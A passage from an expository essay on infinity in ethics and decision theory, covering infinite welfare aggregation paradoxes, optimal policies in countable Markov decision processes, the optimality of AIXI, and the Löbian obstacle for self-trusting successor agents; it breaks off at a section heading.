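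Ord thinks the universe with 99% happy people is better by an infinite amount. The hyperreal numbers he uses for gambles can also measure total welfare, with the sequence of running totals representing a world's value.

Suppose we count outwards from person 0. Among the people from −100 to 100, 101 are happy in A and 51 are happy in B. If we continue, the total is roughly ω in A and ω/2 in B, where ω is the infinite number that the sequence 1, 2, 3, … represents. One more happy person adds exactly 1 to a total, so the Pareto principle holds. Reshuffling finitely many people doesn't change the total, because the running totals eventually agree again. But the infinite reshuffling that turns A into B halves the total. Ord accepts this because no theory can satisfy the Pareto principle and also be unaffected by every infinite reshuffling.

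Ord's method does not settle every comparison. Among the people numbered −100 to 100, world A has one more happy person than world C. Among those numbered −101 to 101, C has one more than A, and the lead keeps alternating as the range widens. Ord treats it as indeterminate which world is better. An additional rule could decide all such cases, but no one can fully specify it.

Ord also notes that if a population has welfare 1, 2, 3 and so on in successive periods, adding an empty period at the beginning changes the sequence to 0, 1, 2 and so on. Nothing seems to have been lost, but taking 1 from every period would give the same sequence, so the Pareto principle applied to periods implies that it is worse.

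The main difficulty is choosing the order, because real people have no natural numbering. I numbered the people in A, B and C for convenience.

Ord says he cannot see how to apply his method to an unordered set of people, so he applies it only to welfare spread out in time or space. For space, he adds up welfare in larger and larger regions around a starting point, but physicists generally think space has no special starting point.

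Ordering by time can also favour a world where everyone ends up suffering forever over one where everyone ends up happy forever, as Cain (1995) shows in *Infinite Utility*. In his example, infinitely many immortal people each stay in one place, and a sphere grows by a foot a year. Everyone inside the sphere suffers and everyone outside it is happy. At any time, only finitely many people are suffering and infinitely many are happy, but the sphere eventually reaches each person, who then suffers forever. If people instead suffer outside the sphere and are happy inside it, each person suffers for a finite time and is then happy forever. Adding up welfare time by time favours the first arrangement, while adding it up person by person favours the second, which Cain thinks is clearly better.

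In a second case, everyone is mortal and only finitely many people are alive at any time. The population starts with one person and triples every month, and everyone lives for 80 years and one month. In one world people have a headache for their first month only, and in the other they have one for the remaining 80 years. At least two thirds of the people alive are always in their first month, so the running total of welfare is always higher in the world with 80-year headaches. Overtaking therefore ranks that world higher, and so do Ord's totals when we add up welfare by time. But if a month with a headache is worth −1 and a month without one is worth 1, each life is worth −959 in that world and 959 in the other.

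### When everyone prefers the worse gamble

Most real choices also involve risk. In *Paradoxes of Infinite Aggregation*, Hong and Russell (2024) describe the owner of Hilbert's Hotel choosing between two ways to make the guests happy. Under Equal and Risky, a single St. Petersburg gamble gives every guest 2ᵏ units of happiness if the first heads comes on toss k. Under Unequal and Safe, the guest in room n gets 2ⁿ units for certain.

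| Guest | Risky: heads on toss 1 | Toss 2 | Toss 3 | Toss 4 | Safe: any result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Room 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 2 |
| Room 2 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 4 |
| Room 3 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 8 |
| Room 4 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 16 |
| Room 5 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 |

Each row compares a gamble of infinite expected value with a fixed finite amount. If expected happiness measures how good a gamble is for a guest, Equal and Risky is better for every guest. Equal and Risky is then better overall by the ex ante Pareto principle, which applies the Pareto idea to people's prospects before the uncertainty is resolved.

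Comparing the columns leads to the opposite conclusion. If the first heads comes on toss 3, Equal and Risky gives everyone 8. Under Unequal and Safe, the guests in rooms 1 and 2 get 6 and 4 less, but those in rooms 4 and 5 get 8 and 24 more, and the gains keep growing in later rooms. The losses total 10 and the gains sum to infinity, so Additivity favours Unequal and Safe. The same is true for every other number of tosses, so Unequal and Safe is better by statewise dominance.

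Wilkinson had already found this conflict in a case where no one can gain more than 2. In the example, a new energy source benefits some people but causes pollution forever. With probability 1/2, person 1 gains 2, the next two people lose 1/2 each, the next four lose 1/4 each, and so on. With probability 1/4, person 1 is unaffected, the next two gain 2 each, the next four lose 1/4 each, the next eight lose 1/8 each, and so on. The pattern continues with probabilities 1/8, 1/16 and so on.

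Every possible outcome has a finite total gain and an infinite total loss, because each group of losers loses 1 in total and there are infinitely many groups. But person 1 has an expected gain of 1, persons 2 and 3 each have an expected gain of 1/4, and persons 4 to 7 each have an expected gain of 1/16. Everyone's expected gain is positive, although the result is certain to be worse overall.

Bostrom, Arntzenius and Meacham have proposed comparing gambles by each person's expected welfare, which would favour the new energy source. Wilkinson objects that a theory of choice should help us bring about better outcomes. He points out that in the first outcome, person 1's gain of 2 exactly cancels the losses of the next six people. By Additivity, the outcome would be equally good if all seven were unaffected. If we replace every outcome with an equally good one in this way, nobody has a positive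 expected gain, and the proposal implies that we should reject the energy source. So the proposal's ranking depends on more than how good and how likely the outcomes are.

Wilkinson instead sums the differences between each outcome and a baseline world before averaging over the outcomes. Every outcome of the energy source is infinitely worse than the baseline, so this method rejects it.

### Two teams

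In Hong and Russell's second puzzle, which does not rely on expected utility or unlimited happiness, the hotel's guests belong to a Red Team and a Blue Team. Each team has infinitely many cohorts, and cohort n has 2 to the power n² members, so the first four have 2, 16, 512 and 65,536. Someone tosses a coin to choose a team, then tosses another coin until it lands heads.

Under One Team Wins, if the first heads comes on toss n, everyone in cohort n of the chosen team gets a cake. Under Both Teams Can Win, nobody gets a cake if the first heads comes on toss 1, and if it comes on toss n + 1, everyone in cohort n of both teams gets one, whichever team was chosen.

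| Guest | One Team Wins: cake if | Both Teams Can Win: cake if | Chance under either |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red, cohort 1 | Red chosen, heads on toss 1 | Heads on toss 2 | 1/4 |
| Blue, cohort 1 | Blue chosen, heads on toss 1 | Heads on toss 2 | 1/4 |
| Red, cohort 2 | Red chosen, heads on toss 2 | Heads on toss 3 | 1/8 |
| Red, cohort 3 | Red chosen, heads on toss 3 | Heads on toss 4 | 1/16 |

Every guest has the same chance of a cake under both options, so by ex ante Pareto the options are equally good. But One Team Wins always produces more cakes:

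| First heads | Cakes under One Team Wins | Cakes under Both Teams Can Win |
|---|---|---|
| Toss 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Toss 2 | 16 | 4 |
| Toss 3 | 512 | 32 |
| Toss 4 | 65,536 | 1,024 |

If more cakes are better, One Team Wins is better by statewise dominance. Every outcome includes only finitely many cakes, so this conflict does not come from comparing infinite totals. But it does require infinitely many cohorts. If cohort 4 were the last, One Team Wins would not dominate, because a first heads on toss 5 would give 131,072 people a cake under Both Teams Can Win and nobody under One Team Wins.

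### Four premises that cannot all be true

Hong and Russell generalise the puzzle into a theorem. It measures goods against a baseline for each person, which can be a fairly good life. These four premises are inconsistent:

- Ex ante Pareto: if one prospect is at least as good as another for every person, it is at least as good overall.
- Statewise dominance: if one prospect turns out better than another in every state, it is better.
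- Interpersonal Compensation: whatever goods a finite group of people receive, some distribution of goods to a finite group of other people would be better overall.
- Stochastic Compensation: for any good that a person would receive in some event, there is a good that would be at least as valuable to them if they received it in any given event that is at least as likely.

The proof builds two prospects in the same way as Two Teams. At each stage, Interpersonal Compensation supplies a new group whose benefits under the first prospect outweigh everything the second provides in the same state. Stochastic Compensation then adds benefits to the second prospect, in later states with the same total probability, that make it at least as good for each member of the group. There is always a later state to use, so the construction can continue without end. The first prospect is then better in every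 state, but the second is at least as good for everyone.

Hong and Russell reject giving up statewise dominance. We compare risky prospects because we want better outcomes, so they think a theory no longer serves that purpose if it ranks a prospect above one that is certain to turn out better.

Stochastic Compensation is also hard to reject. It follows from the principle that a larger chance of a good is at least as valuable as a smaller chance of the same good, which many theories of risk aversion accept. Even some theories that ignore tiny probabilities satisfy it, but those theories also bring ex ante Pareto into conflict with statewise dominance. If a one-in-a-million chance is treated as worthless, and a million people each hold one ticket in a lottery for a cake, then the lottery is worth nothing to anyone. By ex ante Pareto, it is therefore no better than giving out no cake. But someone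 is certain to get a cake, so the lottery is better by statewise dominance.

A theory can escape the theorem by ignoring states that are too strange rather than too improbable. Suppose it ignores any case where the first heads comes after toss 20. Members of cohort 20 then have a chance that counts under One Team Wins, but their equally large chance under Both Teams Can Win is ignored because it depends on toss 21. One Team Wins is therefore better for them, and the conflict disappears. But suppose we change Both Teams Can Win so that everyone gets a hundred cakes if the first 20 tosses are all tails. It now gives a member of cohort 20 twice the chance of a hundred times as many cakes, yet the theory still ranks One Team Wins as better for that person because it ignores the case where those cakes are won.

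Interpersonal Compensation allows, for example, that one person's great loss is worthwhile only if it spares many others from even greater losses, so it does not require that a trivial benefit to many people outweigh a terrible harm to one. It follows from Finite Anonymity and the Pareto principle, since we can give the same goods to other people and then add a little more. The Sum Preorder and Ord's totals therefore both satisfy it, so anyone who extends them to risky prospects must give up one of the other three premises.

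One way to reject Interpersonal Compensation is to give people unequal weights that have a finite sum, such as 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. If welfare lies between 0 and 1, every world then has a finite value, and the other three premises hold. But a gain of 0.001 for person 1 counts for more than raising person 12 and everyone after them from 0 to 1. The alternative is to deny that one person's gain can make up for another's loss. A view that ranks worlds only by the Pareto principle treats people equally, but it implies that saving a drowning child does not make the world better if the rescuer gets muddy shoes. Hong and Russell show that any view that rejects compensation and satisfies permutation invariance must be nearly as restrictive.

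The remaining option is to reject ex ante Pareto. Someone might do so because they care about the overall pattern of good and bad lives and not about who lives them. This view fits well with full anonymity, and it also means rejecting the ordinary Pareto principle in cases like A and B. Others keep the ordinary principle for outcomes and deny only that the same reasoning applies to risks. They must then accept that exposing everyone to a risk of harm can be worse than exposing everyone to a larger risk of the same harm. Hong and Russell find all the consistent positions radical and do not endorse one.

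In *A St Petersburg Paradox for Risky Welfare Aggregation*, Goodsell (2020) argues for giving up a principle he calls Anteriority, which is much like ex ante Pareto. Under Anteriority, two prospects are equally good if each possible person has the same chance of existing in both, and the same chances of each level of welfare if they do exist. In his example, God tosses a coin until it lands tails, which takes n tosses, and then presses a red or a blue button at random. The blue button already creates 2ⁿ people on Saturn. We must choose which button will create 2ⁿ people on Jupiter.

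If we choose red, 2ⁿ people will exist for certain, so there will be 2 people with probability 1/2, 4 with probability 1/4, 8 with probability 1/8, and so on. If we choose blue, there will be either nobody or twice as many people, which gives the same probabilities except that there will be 0 people instead of 2 with probability 1/2. If their lives are good, red is better by stochastic dominance, even though each possible person has the same chance of existing whichever button we choose.

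Goodsell also gives a version with only two people, Ann and Bob, who each face a St. Petersburg gamble over welfare. If they always get the same prize, their possible totals are 4, 8, 16 and so on. Linking the gambles like the earlier tickets D and E, so that one of them, whichever it is, always gets 2, changes neither person's chances but raises every possible total by 2. A limit on how good a life can be would rule out this case but not Two Teams, where nobody gets more than one cake.

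## Optimal policies with infinitely many states, actions or time steps

The standard model of an agent making a series of choices that affect what it can do next is a Markov decision process (MDP). The agent moves between states by choosing actions and receives rewards. The current state and the chosen action determine the probabilities of the next state. A policy is a rule that gives the agent's action, or a probability distribution over actions, in each situation, and it may depend on the whole history so far. A memoryless deterministic policy depends only on the current state and always chooses the same action there.

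Agents in MDPs often maximise discounted reward. A discount factor of 0.9, for example, multiplies the reward at step n by 0.9ⁿ. If no reward exceeds 1, the discounted total over infinitely many steps is at most 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729 + … = 9.

If an MDP has finitely many states and actions, some memoryless deterministic policy maximises discounted reward. Whenever the agent returns to a state, it faces the same decision problem as before, so it gains nothing by acting differently. With ten states and two actions in each, there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 memoryless deterministic policies, so one of them must be at least as good as all the others.

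Kiefer, Mayr and colleagues explain in *Parity Objectives in Countable MDPs* (2017) that the same is true in finite MDPs for goals that an agent either achieves or fails to achieve. With a reachability goal, the agent tries to maximise its probability of reaching a target. With a parity goal, every state has a number, and the agent succeeds if the largest number it sees infinitely often is even. Suppose a server's state is numbered 1 when it is idle, 2 when it answers a request and 3 when it crashes. The server succeeds if it answers infinitely many requests and crashes only finitely often.

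### A reward that grows with waiting

Suppose an agent can stop at any step. Stopping at step n pays 1 − 1/n, and never stopping pays nothing.

| Stop at step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 10 | Never |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | 0 | 0.5 | 0.667 | 0.75 | 0.8 | 0.833 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Reward × 0.9ⁿ | 0 | 0.405 | 0.486 | 0.492 | 0.472 | 0.443 | 0.314 | 0 |

Without discounting, there is no optimal policy, because stopping one step later always gives a higher reward. The supremum is 1, and an agent that stops at step 100 gets within 0.01 of it. But an agent that waits whenever waiting could increase its reward will wait forever and get nothing. Pollock's wine example has the same structure when the owner makes a new decision each year.

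Having infinitely many time steps is not enough to prevent an optimal policy from existing. *Büchi Objectives in Countable MDPs* (Kiefer, Mayr and colleagues, 2019) cites a theorem that some memoryless deterministic policy maximises total undiscounted reward when there are finitely many states and the rewards are bounded. The stopping problem needs infinitely many states because its reward depends on how many steps have passed.

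The problem has an optimal policy once we add a deadline. If the agent must stop by step T, it should stop at T and collect a reward of 1 − 1/T. A later deadline allows a higher reward, but as T grows, the best policy approaches the policy of never stopping, which earns a reward of 0.

Discounting also restores an optimal policy. If the discount factor is g, waiting from step n to step n + 1 multiplies the discounted reward by g × n²/(n² − 1), which is more than 1 only while n² is less than 1/(1 − g). For a factor of 0.9, 1/(1 − g) is 10, so the agent does best to wait at step 3 and stop at step 4. For a factor of 0.999, the best time to stop is step 32, and as the factor approaches 1, the best stopping time grows without limit.

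### How discounting works and what it costs

Discounting works because it makes the distant future matter very little. With a factor of 0.9, everything after step 44 has less than 1% of the total weight. If two policies agree for the first 44 steps and rewards lie between 0 and 1, their values differ by less than 1% of the greatest possible total. This makes value a continuous function of the policy. If the agent also has finitely many actions and possible observations, the set of policies is compact, so an optimal policy exists by the extreme value theorem.

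With infinitely many actions, there may be no optimal policy even when rewards are discounted. Suppose there is only one state, and action n gives a reward of 1 − 1/n each time the agent takes it. Whatever the discount factor, every policy is worse than one that always chooses a sufficiently high-numbered action.

Discounting also changes the agent's goal. In the stopping problem, an agent with a discount factor of 0.9 accepts 0.75 although it could get as close to 1 as it likes. *General Discounting versus Average Reward* (Hutter, 2006) points out that every discount factor effectively limits how far ahead an agent looks, and that for any such limit some task requires looking further. For example, looking five moves ahead is enough for noughts and crosses but not for chess. An agent choosing between slot machines with unknown odds may also settle permanently on the worse one, because the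 discounted future gains from learning more don't make up for the immediate loss.

An agent that looks a fixed number of steps ahead, as many chess programs do, can keep putting off its planned action. In the stopping problem, an agent at step n that looks only one step ahead compares 1 − 1/n for stopping now with 1 − 1/(n + 1) for stopping at the next step. It plans to stop at the next step, but makes the same comparison when it gets there, so it never stops. A constant discount factor avoids this change of plan because the relative weights of two future steps stay the same as they get closer. An agent that plans at step 1 to stop at step 4 still wants to stop when it reaches step 4.

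Hyperbolic discounting, which some psychologists and economists use to describe people, does not have this property. It makes a day's delay matter more when the reward is close than when it is a year away. *Generalised Discount Functions applied to a Monte-Carlo AImu Implementation* (2017) found in simulations that hyperbolic discounting could make an agent procrastinate.

Hutter proposes giving each step a fixed weight, for example 1/(k(k + 1)) for step k, instead of weighting rewards by how far away they are. The weights from step k onwards add up to 1/k, and half of that total lies in the next k steps. The agent therefore looks about 10 steps ahead at step 10 and about 1,000 steps ahead at step 1,000, without changing its plans. But these weights fall steeply at first, so in the stopping problem the agent stops at step 2.

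Another alternative is to maximise the long-run average reward per step, but this average may not exist even when every reward is 0 or 1. Hutter gives the example of a single 1, then two 0s, four 1s, eight 0s and so on. The running average falls to 1/3 at the end of each run of 0s and rises to about 2/3 at the end of each run of 1s, so it never converges.

### Goals that need infinite memory

An MDP with infinitely many states may have no optimal policy, even for a reachability goal. The earlier game with a 1/n chance of Hell is an example if stopping at step n reaches the target with probability 1 − 1/n and otherwise leaves the agent stuck forever.

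Reachability goals always have near-optimal policies that use no memory. For some other goals, a near-optimal policy needs unlimited memory. Kiefer and colleagues give an example, which we can picture as a room with infinitely many doors. The agent's goal is to return to the room infinitely often. Door i has a 1/2ⁱ chance of trapping the agent forever, and otherwise leads back to the room.

If the agent uses doors 8, 9, 10 and so on in order, its total risk is at most 1/256 + 1/512 + … = 1/128. The agent can make this risk as small as it likes by starting with a later door, so the supremum is a probability of 1. No policy reaches it, because the first door the agent uses always carries some risk.

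A memoryless agent, even one that chooses doors at random, faces the same positive risk on every visit, so it eventually falls into the trap with probability 1. An agent with finite memory does too, because it has only finitely many ways of choosing a door, and even the safest carries some fixed risk. Every finite-memory policy therefore succeeds with probability 0, although policies with infinite memory can succeed with probability as close to 1 as we like.

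The argument for finite MDPs fails here because infinitely many positive risks need not have a smallest one. The gambler's ruin problem shows this without any choices. Suppose a gambler wins $1 with probability 0.6 and loses $1 with probability 0.4 in each round. A gambler with n dollars eventually goes broke with probability (2/3)ⁿ, which is positive for every n but less than 1 unless the gambler is already broke. In a finite system, if ruin is possible from every state, it eventually happens with probability 1.

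In the room with doors, the agent needs to remember only how many steps it has taken, because the step count determines how many doors it has used. In a second example from Kiefer and colleagues, door i has a 1/2ⁱ chance of leading to a prize, a 1/3ⁱ chance of leading to a trap, and otherwise leads straight back. The agent wants infinitely many prizes. If it uses each door once, the expected number of prizes is at most 1, so it gets only finitely many. If it instead uses door i a total of 2ⁱ times before moving on, it can expect about one prize from each door, while its chance of being trapped there is at most (2/3)ⁱ. By starting at door 15, it can keep its total chance of being trapped below 1%.

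In 1979, T. P. Hill asked whether a step counter is always enough memory for near-optimal policies when the goal is to visit a set of target states infinitely often. Forty years later, Kiefer and colleagues proved that it is not. In their example MDP, policies can succeed with probability arbitrarily close to 1, but every policy that uses only the current state and a step counter succeeds with probability 0. The agent passes through a series of ever larger trees of states, each of which contains target states. Trying to reach a target carries a risk, so once the agent has reached one in the current tree, it should avoid that risk until the next tree. It needs one extra bit of memory to record whether it has reached one. Kiefer and colleagues also proved that a step counter and one bit are enough for every goal of this type.

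Mayr and Munday (2021), in *Strategy Complexity of Mean Payoff, Total Payoff and Point Payoff Objectives*, find that average-reward goals can require even more memory. In their construction, chance repeatedly selects one of several branches, and the agent can succeed only by making the matching choice. The number of branches keeps growing, so any finite memory eventually becomes too small. An agent that tracks its total reward so far can work out which branch it came from, and a step counter supplies the other information it needs.

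The table shows how much memory is enough for near-optimal policies in MDPs with countably many states. It combines these results with those in *Strategy Complexity of Limsup and Liminf Threshold Objectives in Countable MDPs* (Mayr and Munday, 2022). In a finite MDP, every goal in the table has an optimal policy that needs no memory.

| Goal | Finitely many possible next states from each state | Infinitely many next states allowed |
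|---|---|---|
| Maximise discounted reward, with bounded rewards | None | None |
| Reach a target once | None | None |
| Avoid certain states, or visit them only finitely often | None | Step counter |
| Visit a target infinitely often | Step counter and one bit | Step counter and one bit |
| Keep the long-run average reward at 0 or above | Step counter and reward counter | Step counter and reward counter |
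| Parity with the numbers 1, 2 and 3 | Infinite memory | Infinite memory |

The last goal can require infinite memory even when an optimal policy exists. In one of Kiefer and colleagues' examples, the agent repeatedly climbs a ladder and can leave it at any rung. Leaving returns it to the bottom, either directly through a state numbered 2 or by way of a state numbered 3. The higher the agent climbs before leaving, the less likely it is to pass through 3. If it climbs one rung higher each time, then with probability 1 it sees 3 only finitely often, and so succeeds. An agent with finite memory succeeds with probability 0.

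### AIXI and lazy immortals

An agent in an MDP usually knows how its actions affect the world. AIXI, which Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000, is a model of an ideal agent that has to learn this. In each cycle, the agent acts and then receives an observation and a reward. AIXI considers every computable environment, meaning every rule a program could follow to produce observations and rewards. An environment whose shortest program is K bits long gets a weight of 1/2ᴷ, so a 10-bit environment has about a thousand times the weight of a 20-bit one. AIXI updates these weights as it learns, and follows a policy with the highest expected reward.

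According to *From AGI to ASI* (2026), AIXI is optimal in the sense that no other agent has a higher expected reward averaged over all computable environments with these weights. Another agent may do better in a particular environment.

This definition needs some limit on the agent's future, such as discounting or a finite lifetime. Hutter's first paper on AIXI, *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity*, describes an environment in which an agent with a lifetime of T cycles should output 0 for r cycles and then 1 for r² cycles, where r + r² = T. Roughly speaking, the agent works first and collects its reward later. It works for 10 cycles and collects for 100 if its lifetime is 110 cycles, and works for 100 and collects for 10,000 if its lifetime is 10,100. The time spent working grows with the lifetime, and an agent with an infinite lifetime never starts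 collecting.

Hutter later gave a simpler example with the same rewards as the stopping problem, and summed it up as "Immortal agents are lazy". Infinity causes the failure, not uncomputability, since the agent can know exactly how its environment works and a very short program can simulate it.

Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, extend AIXI from sums of rewards to more general utility functions, which assign a utility to each complete history of actions and observations. They use the stopping problem to show that some of these utility functions have no optimal policy, and prove that an optimal policy exists whenever the utility function is continuous. A utility function is continuous in this setting if a long enough beginning of any history determines its utility to any desired precision.

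The undiscounted stopping problem fails this condition. Waiting forever has a utility of 0, but an agent that has waited any finite number of steps can still stop and get almost 1. With a discount factor of 0.9, an agent that has waited 100 steps can get at most 0.9¹⁰¹, or about 0.00002, so the utility function is continuous.

Uncomputability causes a separate difficulty. Some programs stop producing observations, and no algorithm can identify all of them in advance. The probabilities that AIXI assigns to the next observation can therefore add up to less than 1. Researchers have often interpreted the missing probability as the chance that the agent dies. Wyeth and Hutter suggest that it could instead represent ignorance about what happens next, with the agent assuming the worst.

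The choice between these interpretations can change what the agent does. In one example, action 1 always gives a reward of 1, while action 2 gives a reward of 2 but has a 1/2 chance of ending the interaction before the reward arrives. Rewards at successive steps are weighted 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. Always taking action 1 has a value of 1. If the missing probability means death, always taking action 2 has a value of 2/3. But if it means ignorance, and 1 is the lowest possible reward, the agent assumes that it will receive 1 at each remaining step. Always taking action 2 then has a value of 4/3, so the agent prefers it.

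### Unbounded utility with a universal prior

An agent can have unbounded utility and still have well-defined expected utilities if extreme outcomes are sufficiently unlikely. de Blanc (2007), in *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions*, proves that this is impossible for agents like AIXI. The theorem applies to any agent with a computable, unbounded utility function that gives every computable hypothesis consistent with its evidence a positive probability. These probabilities need not be computable, but each must be at least as large as some positive number that a program can calculate from the hypothesis. The proof has four steps:

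1. List all programs, and let B(n) be the largest number that any of the first n programs outputs before halting. Like the Busy Beaver numbers, B(n) exceeds any given computable function of n infinitely often.
2. For each program that halts, construct a hypothesis that agrees with everything the agent has observed so far, but predicts an outcome whose utility is at least as large in size as the program's output. A search can always find such an outcome because the utility function is computable and unbounded.
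3. The probability of each of these hypotheses is at least some computable amount, so 1 divided by that amount is also computable. By step 1, the utilities exceed it infinitely often.
4. Infinitely many terms in the expected utility, each a probability multiplied by a utility, therefore have a size of at least 1. The sum cannot settle on a finite value.

de Blanc (2009), in *Convergence of Expected Utility For Universal AI*, proves a similar result for agents that interact with an environment repeatedly. If utility has no upper limit, then every policy has an expected utility that is either infinite or undefined. The agent cannot use expected utility to choose between policies, and no finite amount of evidence changes this.

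This result requires unbounded utility, since a bounded utility function always has a finite expectation. The usual way to keep the expectation finite when utility is unbounded is to make extreme outcomes very unlikely. A prior with a computable lower bound cannot make them unlikely enough, because the utility of the best outcome a program can produce grows with the program's length faster than any computable function. More computing power would not help the agent, because the expected utilities it is trying to calculate do not exist.

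De Blanc thinks the most questionable assumption in the 2009 proof is that utility depends only on what the agent perceives. This is like assuming that people care about their perceptions of their families rather than about their families.

### Agents that eventually do well

In *Asymptotically Optimal Agents*, Lattimore and Hutter (2011) call an agent strongly asymptotically optimal for a class of environments if, in every one of them, the gap between the value of its policy and the best value available from its current position shrinks to zero. This definition allows for the early mistakes of an agent that starts out ignorant. They prove that if the discount weights are computable, no agent is strongly asymptotically optimal for the class of all deterministic computable environments.

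To see how the proof works, suppose the discount factor is 0.9 and values are scaled so that a reward of 1 at every step has a total value of 1. At each step the agent plays up or down.

1. In the first environment, up always pays 1/2 and down pays 0. Playing down three times in a row costs the agent about 0.14 in value, even if it plays up forever afterwards. A strongly asymptotically optimal agent can do this only finitely often, so after some step T it never does it again.
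2. The second environment is the same as the first until step T. After that, playing down three times in a row unlocks a reward of 1 for the third down and every later one.
3. The agent never discovers this. It sees the same rewards in both environments, so it acts in the same way in both. Its value in the second environment is at most 0.5, but always playing down would be worth 0.81.

This happens because there are infinitely many possible environments, and the better reward may become available at any time. If the agent knew that the better reward would be available by step 1,000 or not at all, it could play down three times after step 1,000 and then settle on the better action forever. Uncomputability is not the cause, since the proof also applies to agents that no computer could run, and the second environment is easy to compute once we know T.

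However, the proof assumes that the agent does not choose at random. *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2019) describes an agent that does, and proves that with probability 1 it becomes optimal in this sense in every computable environment, including random ones. If an agent explores with probability 1/t at step t, its chance of exploring shrinks to zero, but it can still explore infinitely often because 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … is infinite. There is then no step T after which it is certain not to explore.

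The agent Inq plans exploratory expeditions of every length and is more likely to follow those it expects to learn more from. The result requires that the agent not look further and further ahead as it gets older. A constant discount factor meets this requirement, but Hutter's weights of 1/(k(k + 1)) do not.

Lattimore and Hutter also consider weak asymptotic optimality, which requires only that the average gap shrink to zero. With a constant discount factor, some agent achieves this in every deterministic computable environment, but no computable deterministic agent does. The environment can run such an agent's program to predict its next action, then give a reward of 0 for that action and 1 for any other. This failure is due to the limits of computation, because an environment that did this to an uncomputable agent would not itself be computable.

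With the weights 1/(k(k + 1)), even uncomputable agents fail. An agent at step t has to explore for about t more steps to find out whether a long investment would lead to a better reward. If it keeps doing this, it spends a substantial share of its time exploring, so its average gap does not shrink to zero, but if it stops, it may miss the better reward.

Hutter conjectured that AIXI is weakly asymptotically optimal in every computable environment. Laurent Orseau disproved this in 2010 by showing that AIXI eventually stops exploring.

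Even the strong standard is less demanding than it sounds, because it compares the agent only with what is still possible from its current position. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (2020) points out that an agent in an inescapable trap is acting optimally, since no policy could do better from there.

Even in finite, computable settings, an agent may be unable to do well in every environment. Hutter's *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* describes two environments in which the agent's first action sends it permanently to heaven or hell. The action that leads to heaven in one leads to hell in the other. An agent that does not know which environment it is in cannot be sure of doing well, even if it lives for only two steps.

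### Every policy is Pareto optimal

Hutter proved that AIXI is Pareto optimal, meaning that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. However, *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) proves that every policy is Pareto optimal over the class of all computable environments, so Pareto optimality over this class does not distinguish AIXI from any other policy.

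Suppose policy Q does at least as well as policy P in every environment and better in at least one. The two policies must then choose different actions after some history. Consider an environment that produces this history, then gives reward 1 forever if the agent's next action is the one P would choose, and reward 0 forever otherwise. P does better than Q in this environment, which contradicts the assumption.

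Every policy is Pareto optimal because, for each action, the class includes an environment that favours it. This does not depend on infinity or uncomputability. The new environment needs only finitely many states, and it is computable even if P is not, because its program has to store only one of P's actions. The same result holds for a single choice between two actions if there are two possible environments, each rewarding a different action.

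AIXI's remaining claim to optimality depends on its prior, which weights each environment by the length of its shortest program. That length depends on the programming language. Leike and Hutter show that for any computable policy, some choice of language makes AIXI follow that policy for as long as it expects at least a small reward from it. The resulting "dogmatic" prior gives a large weight to an environment that behaves normally until the agent departs from the policy, and gives no reward from then on. AIXI never departs from the policy while that expectation holds, so it gets no evidence against this environment. With a suitable language, even doing nothing can score almost as high as any policy on the measure of intelligence that AIXI maximises.

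*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) still describes AIXI as a theoretical gold standard for a single learning agent, but notes that a bad prior can prevent it from ever acting optimally. A prior can discourage exploration in the same way when there are only a few slot machines to choose from, so this problem doesn't depend on the setting being infinite either.

Uncomputability limits how closely a real machine could imitate AIXI. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of AIXI*, prove that no program can approximate AIXI's choices, even if it can revise its answer as often as necessary before settling on the right one. The main obstacle is ties. Either of two equally good actions will do, but a program may never be able to establish that they are equally good. Leike and Hutter also prove that a program can approximate an epsilon-optimal version of AIXI, which does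 not need to detect ties because it may choose either action when their values are close enough.

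## Trust in an endless chain of successors

The definition of AIXI assumes that every later choice also maximises expected utility, so AIXI doesn't need to check whether its future self will choose well. A machine that can rewrite its own program, or build another machine to take over its work, has no such guarantee. *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares) studies agents that treat their future versions as part of the environment. Such an agent has to work out how a successor will behave before handing over a task.

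Their agent has a default action for every situation, which may be to do nothing, and a component that suggests alternatives. Each suggestion comes with a formal proof that it has at least as much expected utility as the default. The agent checks the proof and, if it is valid, follows the suggestion. The proofs use a theory, which is a set of axioms and everything that follows from them. One example is ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory. A theory is consistent if it proves no contradiction, and sound if everything it proves is true. If the theory is sound, the agent never takes an action with less expected utility than its default.

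Suppose the suggestion is to build a successor of the same design. We can see that this is safe without knowing what the successor will do, because it will either take its default action or have a proof that another action is at least as good. For the agent to use this argument, it must prove that whatever the successor's theory proves about the successor's actions is true.

### Löb's theorem

Löb's theorem, published in 1955, applies to any theory that includes basic arithmetic and whose axioms a program can list. If such a theory T proves "if T proves S, then S is true", then T already proves S. The theorem follows from Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, which states that no consistent theory of this kind proves its own consistency:

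1. Suppose T proves "if T proves S, then S is true".
2. Add the axiom "S is false" to T. The enlarged theory proves that T does not prove S.
3. If T does not prove S, then adding "S is false" to T cannot produce a contradiction. The enlarged theory can follow this reasoning, so it proves its own consistency.
4. By Gödel's theorem, the enlarged theory is inconsistent. So T already proves S.

An agent that trusted its own theory about every statement could therefore prove every statement, including 0 = 1. Trusting it only about the successor's actions doesn't help because, as Fallenstein and Soares point out, T would then prove that every possible action is at least as good as the successor's default, which would make the default the worst possible policy. So a consistent agent cannot use this argument to justify a successor that uses the same theory, however safe the successor is. Yudkowsky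 and Marcello Herreshoff named this the Löbian obstacle.

The obstacle also affects the Gödel machine, Jürgen Schmidhuber's design for a program that rewrites itself whenever it can prove that the rewrite is better than carrying on. Fallenstein and Soares find a further difficulty. The machine cannot prove that its theory is consistent, so it cannot rule out that a later version will find a contradiction, use it to prove any statement, and happen to choose the best possible action. It therefore cannot prove that any rewrite is strictly better than carrying on.

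### The procrastination paradox

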